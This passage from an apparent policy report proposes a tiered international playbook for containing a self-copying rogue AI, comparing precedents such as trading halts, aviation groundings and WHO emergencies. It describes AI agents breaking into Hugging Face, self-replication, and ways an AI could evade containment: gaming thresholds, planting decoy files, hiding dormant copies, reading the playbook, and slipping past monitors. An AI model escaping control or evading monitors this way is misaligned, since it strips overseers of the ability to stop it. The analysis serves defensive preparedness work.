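The trading halt, the fastest of these arrangements, relies on the S&P 500, which one company calculates and no exchange disputes. Nobody publishes a count of an AI's copies, and any such count would lag behind the actual number. If governments agreed to act at 100 known copies but responders could find only one in ten, there would be 1,000 copies before governments acted. At the pace of Palisade's test, that would be three hours after the actual number reached 100.

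A threshold based on confirmed facts might be easier to use. For example, governments could agree to block named addresses once response teams in three countries had each found the same model running on machines it had broken into. This would still take some judgment, but much less than deciding whether an event is "extraordinary." Unlike a volcano or a virus, however, a capable AI could exploit the threshold by staying in two countries until it was ready, or by planting copies of its files in a third to make governments cut off the wrong network.

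The internet has about 11,000 carriers and no controllers, so no organization could carry out a containment order the way the FAA's controllers did. Stock exchanges are a better model because they are separate companies, many of them competitors, and each halts trading on its own market when the same message arrives. Cloud providers and large carriers could agree to respond to a signed alert by each blocking the listed addresses on its own network. Companies outside the agreement would react later, as CME did, and probably by much more than a minute. A regulator can punish exchanges for trading through a halt, but no regulator has that power over carriers in twenty countries.

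Smaller actions are easier to reverse. A 15-minute halt costs most investors little, and exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, as options exchanges did with about 5,000 in March 2020. Blocking 300 servers for an hour is similar. Disconnecting a national carrier is more like closing Europe's airspace, but more dangerous, because grounded planes are safe while a hospital cut off from its records is not. A market halt also stops everyone at once, while an AI behind a network block could keep working on the machines it already has. Advance authority therefore involves the same trade-off as the request to Guizhou, since the small blocks that are easiest to justify would contain the least.

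Practice would be the easiest condition to meet. Four times a year, carriers and cloud companies could hold a test in which an authorized team sends a signed order to block an address that exists only for the test. Engineers could measure from outside the networks how many applied the block, how long they took and how many lifted it afterward. No government would have to reveal anything secret, and a company that failed would find out before an emergency. But blocking a test address wouldn't show whether a carrier would disconnect a paying customer.

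Incentives are the least favorable part of the comparison with these precedents. Airlines wanted their planes on the ground on September 11, and central banks on both sides of a swap line gain from it. But when a country reports an outbreak, others often close their borders to it. Similarly, a company that reports an escaped model could face lawsuits and lose customers, and neighbors might cut off a country that reports infected data centers. An agreement could make reporting safer by promising that, for the first few hours, others will block only the listed addresses, and by paying for losses from honest mistakes. However, the Ebola travel bans show how readily governments ignore advice to limit restrictions when their voters are frightened.

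| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who may refuse | Time taken | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US landing order, 2001 | Attacks; no set threshold | FAA | Controllers and pilots | Pilots with an emergency on board | About 2.5 hours | About 4,500 aircraft landed safely |
| Canada's diversions, 2001 | US closure | Transport minister | Controllers and airports | Canada | Hours | Over 200 flights accepted |
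| European aviation crisis cell | Serious disruption | Each country, with the cell's advice | National authorities | Every country | Five days to agree in 2010, before the cell existed | Far fewer cancellations in 2011, with less troublesome ash |
| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Second crash; no set threshold | Each regulator | Airlines | Every regulator | One day in China, over three in the US | Worldwide grounding, uneven return |
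| US trading halts | Index falls of 7%, 13% or 20% | Rules set in advance | Exchanges | No US stock exchange | Seconds; about a minute for futures | Four orderly halts in March 2020 |
| Central bank swap lines | Request for dollars | The Fed and its partner | Central banks | Either side | Days | About $450 billion in use at the peak |
| WHO emergency | Three criteria, applied by judgment | Director-General | Governments | Every government | Over four months in 2014; two days after confirmation in 2026 | Late or widely ignored in several cases |
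| Joint containment of a rogue AI | None agreed | Each government or company, for its own networks | Carriers, cloud companies and others | Nearly everyone | Unknown | Never tried |

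## Proposals for pre-authorized international playbooks against a rogue AI

Several research groups have proposed parts of a plan for joint international action against a rogue AI, which nobody has yet tried. A pre-authorized playbook is a written plan that sets out in advance what triggers a response, who decides, what actions to take and how to reverse them. With a playbook, a cloud company that detected the AI would already know whom to tell, and a network carrier in another country would already have agreed what to do. Most published proposals don't go this far. They concentrate on governments and AI developers, and give little attention to the companies that would have to disconnect the machines.

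### What should trigger it

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when an AI outside human control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and a set of warning signs, and that developers write rules for escalating an alarm and practice them regularly.

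*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a way to measure the danger, using a warning method borrowed from intelligence agencies. It lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and sets out a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers see the indicators only in tests. At level 4, incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, and at level 5 the usual controls no longer work. The authors' think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, later applied the indicators to the summer's incidents in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

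This scale could help officials judge whether the general danger is rising, but it would be a poor trigger for containment. The levels depend largely on how many incidents people have seen, so a single model copying itself every 54 minutes might count as an isolated incident, which is level 2.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sorted events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging but still possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. They worried that a vague definition would cause false alarms. However, officials could place an event in these categories only after seeing how it turned out, and ten copies on rented servers would look like a deviation. Despite the title, most of the paper's advice is about prevention,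 such as limiting an AI's permissions, and emergency response plans are only one item in a list.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposed that responders take a measure once the AI has done roughly as much damage as the measure itself would do. This seems too slow for a threat that keeps doubling, because the damage could double again within the hour. It would be better to compare the damage the measure would do now with the damage it could still prevent.

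Wilkinson and colleagues wanted governments to agree on "red lines" beforehand and to have emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions. For containment, a usable red line might be that an AI has copied itself onto a server without the server owner's permission. A company can check this the first time it happens, without judging the AI's goals or how much harm it may do.

### Who would act

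Gruetzemacher described three classes of containment. Class 0 affects at most a single data center. Class 1 can shut down cloud regions and networks, and Class 2 can shut down power supplies and factories, with catastrophic side effects.

He also separated accidents from AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, he recommended automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Against an AI that resists, people would authorize each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the AI was contained. A self-copying AI would probably fall into the second group, so the slower procedure would apply even though the AI spreads quickly. Responders might also not know in the first hour which kind they were facing. Gruetzemacher acknowledged that he had not explained how to tell the two apart, and that he had left out international coordination,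 which he considered essential.

Wilkinson and colleagues paid more attention to governments. They recommended drafting treaties before a crisis, citing a US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which existed in draft for years before countries adopted it in 2016. They also wanted national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, to form rapid-response teams across borders. These institutes already have agreements with leading developers, so they might recognize an escaped model sooner than an ordinary response team. But Wilkinson and colleagues thought it was most feasible to start with teams from allied countries, and those teams wouldn't help with copies in Guizhou, China.

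The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has called for an AI emergency playbook that adapts tools from other kinds of crisis. It distinguishes failures of safety or reliability, breaches of security or privacy, and deliberate misuse. An AI that escaped a test and then broke into a hospital's computer systems would fall into both of the first two groups, so separate teams for each could lose time deciding which was in charge.

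The op-ed *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* argues that governments already have the legal tools and need only agree on how and when to use them. This is partly right, but governments' powers under the ITU's constitution are of little help to a carrier that acts without an order.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Main actions | Role of carriers and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
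| Somani and colleagues | None yet; they want shared criteria | Developers and governments | Escalation rules, exercises, fast containment measures | None in the main recommendations |
| Stix and colleagues | Three degrees of harm | Policymakers and organizations that deploy AI | Limits on where AI runs and what it may do | No specific emergency role |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5 | Organizations that monitor AI | Monitoring and matching safeguards | No specific emergency role |
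| Gruetzemacher | Damage similar to that of the containment measure | Automatic for accidents; officials if the AI resists | From isolating one system to cutting power | Their equipment is a target, but they get no specific duties |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Red lines agreed beforehand | Governments, with AI safety institutes | Emergency powers, shutdown tools, expert teams | Telecommunications companies share information |

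None of these proposals has legal force, and none would tell the engineer in Frankfurt what to do at 2 a.m.

### Stopping unless the alarm is false

The clearest rule anyone has adopted covers one company's own computers. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

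Under OpenAI's rule, staff stop a test when they are unsure whether it should continue. If they needed permission to stop it, the test would continue while they looked for a manager or argued about the evidence.

The new rule also changes the question on-call staff have to answer. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff asked whether an alert was serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, and it wasn't. On July 19, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC if the alert had received top priority. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five hours after that time.

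The disadvantage is that staff will stop a lot of harmless work. As an invented example, suppose they get 100 serious alerts a year, of which two are real, and can settle 70% of each kind within half an hour. The remaining 30 alerts include, on average, 0.6 real ones. Pausing all 30 would mean about 49 needless stops for every real danger that a permission rule would have let continue. A laboratory could probably accept that ratio when pausing its own tests, but a carrier couldn't disconnect 49 companies needlessly for every one that posed a real danger. A default of stopping therefore suits only small actions that are easy to reverse.

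The rule also depends on the alert arriving. OpenAI told Axios that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which doesn't always reflect what is driving its actions, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out. In ten trials, Anthropic's monitoring system never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks, and it caught only eight of them every time, Axios reported.

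OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision, which would save the second half hour but leave nobody to catch a false alarm.

A stronger version would build the default into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid license, so a rogue AI's computers would stop when the license ran out. That could help with copies on servers nobody has found. But the chips would need much stronger protection against tampering, and the countries that have them would need to agree to require the licensing. The proposal would not affect chips already in use.

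### What governments have agreed to

The most prominent recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves."

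All four promises concern what happens inside a company. None of them requires a cloud provider to suspend another company's escaped model, or a carrier to help. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They do not include Amazon or Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, or any Tier 1 carrier.

The accord could still become a starting point. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have until December 31 to hire auditors and announce a plan for technical safety controls, and until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum internal standards. OpenAI's pause rule would fit easily into those standards. A promise to send cloud companies a description of an escaped model within an hour would be harder to agree on, but more useful to other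 countries.

An earlier US executive order, from June 2, encouraged federal agencies to use AI for cyberdefense, set up a voluntary framework for working with leading developers, and made AI-enabled cybercrime an enforcement priority. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions no plan for containment abroad.

No published government plan appears to authorize companies in several countries to disconnect a rogue AI together. Zhang and colleagues noted that China's AI Safety Governance Framework now includes preventing loss of control as a principle and calls for more agreement on tackling the risk together, but the framework isn't binding. The EU's Cyber Blueprint applies across borders but mostly coordinates information and advice. The US-China incident channel has no published procedure for containment.

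### A playbook for rented servers

Rented servers are a good place to start, because a hosting company can suspend each copy of the AI. Suppose an AI is running on servers in six countries and paying for them with stolen cards. The playbook's members might be ten cloud companies, twenty large carriers and five national response teams. The companies could join by contract, without waiting for a treaty, and change their customer terms to allow the actions below.

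| | Tier 1: freeze accounts | Tier 2: block addresses | Tier 3: isolate a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A member finds an AI copying itself without permission | Response teams in two countries have each examined a copy | Copies keep spreading from a provider that can't or won't stop them |
| Action | Each cloud company freezes matching accounts, keeps the disks and cancels stolen keys | Carriers and cloud companies drop traffic to and from listed addresses | Carriers drop the provider's routes |
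| Who approves | The company's own duty officer | Any three of the five response teams | The same three, plus the government of the provider's country |
| Who pays for a mistake | The cloud company, within the limits of its contract | A shared fund pays 95% and the company that acted pays 5% | The governments that approved it |
| When it ends | After 24 hours, unless the company finds the AI on the disk | After two hours, unless three teams renew it | After 24 hours, unless the provider's government extends it |

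The pre-authorized actions deliberately exclude cutting a whole country off from the internet. That would do so much damage, and look so much like an attack, that no on-duty operator should have the power to order it.

Tier 1 doesn't clearly fit any of Gruetzemacher's classes. Freezing a few dozen accounts does much less damage than closing one data center, which he allows in Class 0, but it has to happen in several countries at once. He expected severity to jump once an incident spread beyond one data center, but responders to a model on rented servers could act in many countries with little disruption.

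Forged alerts are a risk even at Tier 1, so a Tier 1 alert should describe the AI's files and behavior and let each company search its own machines. A forged alert describing a program that nobody runs would then do nothing, but one describing a popular backup program could do a lot of harm. If an alert matches more than, say, one customer in 10,000, a person should have to examine it before the company freezes anyone. That check would slow the response to an AI that really had infected many customers, but it would also guard against mistakes like CrowdStrike's faulty update.

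Tier 2 is easier to misuse for censorship. A government could claim that an opposition newspaper's server was running a rogue AI and ask for a block. But it would need other countries' response teams to sign, and the company hosting the server could look for the AI and object if it found none. The members should publish every address within a week of blocking it, so that courts and journalists can check the list. Three close allies might still abuse the system together, so no three of the five signers should belong to the same alliance. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted courts and strict transparency rules to limit emergency powers for the same reason.

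At Tier 3, the provider's own government has a veto. This protects countries from losing a network because of a foreign dispute. But if a government refuses to admit that its provider has a problem, carriers would have to decide separately and at their own risk, as they do now.

The fund is meant to make carriers less hesitant. In the earlier example, the Frankfurt carrier needed to be about 91% sure that an alarm was real. If the fund paid 95% of the €10 million that a false alarm would cost, the carrier would risk only €500,000 and need to be about 33% sure. Paying the remaining 5% would give the carrier a reason to check that the order is genuine. Customers who lost service by mistake could claim from the fund instead of suing the carrier in a foreign court.

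Restoration would have to be slower than containment. Gruetzemacher warned that an AI might hide inactive copies of itself on ordinary devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments relax their measures. He argued that responders should remove the threat before lifting containment, and suggested restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode." Cloud companies could follow this advice by replacing stolen keys, searching each frozen disk, and then reconnecting customers in small groups, with a quiet period between groups. A clinic whose server had matched the description by accident could go first, since its disk would contain no copy.

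An AI could also read the playbook and stay in one country to avoid triggering Tier 2, so Tier 1 applies no matter how few countries the AI has reached. The members can publish the tiers, the signers and the rules on payment, while keeping the keys, phone numbers and search methods secret. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a lock works and rely on keeping the key safe.

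Gruetzemacher argued that strong preparations could deter an AI from trying to escape by making it less certain of success. That might work on an AI that plans carefully and has something to lose. But the preparations could also encourage an AI to move faster or hide better, and there is no evidence yet about which is more likely.

### Hour by hour

The playbook's benefit depends mainly on when joint action starts. The comparison below begins at 2 a.m., when a cloud company's monitoring raises an alert about the AI. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and combines delays from real events with assumptions.

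Based on events described earlier:

- The copies double every 54 minutes, as in Palisade's test.
- In the improvised response, the first company takes about five and a half hours to start acting, as OpenAI did on July 19.
- In the playbook, staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. This is OpenAI's rule, and no cloud company has tested it for this purpose.

Assumed:

- The AI has ten copies at the time of the alert and never runs out of servers.
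- The first company holds so few copies that freezing them hardly changes the total.
- With the playbook, it takes an hour after the first freeze to warn the other members and search their machines. The members then act together every hour.
- Members host 80% of new copies and find 90% of the copies on their own servers in each search. From the second round on, carriers and response teams stop 70% of the rest.
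- Without the playbook, foreign officials and lawyers start work at nine and need 90 minutes to agree.
- The AI doesn't change its methods in response.

| Hours after the alert | With the playbook | Copies left | Improvised response | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One company gets the alert | 10 | The same | 10 |
| 0.5 | It freezes the account by default | 15 | Staff discuss the alert | 15 |
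| 1.5 | All member cloud companies freeze matching accounts | 9 | Still discussing it | 32 |
| 2.5 | Second freeze; carriers block addresses | 4 | Still discussing it | 69 |
| 3.5 | Third round | 1 or 2 | Still discussing it | 150 |
| 4.5 | Fourth round | Under 1 on average | Still discussing it | 320 |
| 5.5 | Search for hidden copies | Under 1 on average | The first company starts suspending accounts | 690 |
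| 7 | Search continues | Under 1 on average | Offices open abroad | 2,200 |
| 8.5 | First customers return | Under 1 on average | Other companies and carriers start to act | 7,000 |

The playbook's members start joint action seven hours sooner than improvised responders, when there are about 1/220 as many copies. If the improvised responders worked as well as the members once they started, they would still need about nine hours longer to bring the average number of copies below one.

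Carriers and response teams make a large difference in this example. If the cloud companies acted alone, they would keep removing copies from their own servers, but copies at other providers would survive and send out new ones, and the total would still double about every three hours. A plan that includes only governments and AI developers would do worse unless those participants could get cloud companies to act within the same few hours.

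The advantage shrinks if the AI spreads more slowly. If it doubled every 12 hours, there would be about 11 copies when the playbook's members first acted together and 16 when the improvised responders did. In that case, taking time to check the evidence might matter more than preventing five more copies.

An improvised response could also be much faster than this one. Microsoft had protection against FoxBlade ready within three hours, by which time this AI would have about 100 copies. But an improvised response could also take days, as it did in Estonia. The playbook's delays are the least certain numbers in the comparison, because nobody has tried the playbook. A drill with a harmless program that copies itself onto test servers at the ten companies could replace several assumptions with measurements.

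The assumption that the AI doesn't adapt is probably the most generous to both sides. After the first freeze, a capable AI would see copies disappear and might change its files, stop using rented servers or go quiet. The members would then need a new description for each search, and the playbook might gain them only a few hours.

### Could a playbook weaken prevention?

A good emergency plan might make people careless. A company that expects others to catch its model could spend less on containing it, and a government could cite the playbook to resist calls for stricter rules. Stix and colleagues considered it most robust to avoid giving AI systems the access and resources that would make losing control of them dangerous. Their case is strong when the same money and staff could go to either prevention or emergency response, since a model that never escapes requires no cross-border response.

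The playbook could reduce this problem by requiring a developer whose carelessness let a model escape to repay the fund for every mistaken block during the response. An escape would then cost the developer more than it would without a playbook. The rule wouldn't work as well for an open model like Alibaba's Qwen, because the person who lost control of it might be unknown or unable to pay.

Prevention also includes early detection, which no playbook can replace, because the timetable starts only when a company gets an alert. A team that can freeze accounts within 30 minutes of an alert will still be too late if its monitoring misses the first thousand copies of the AI.
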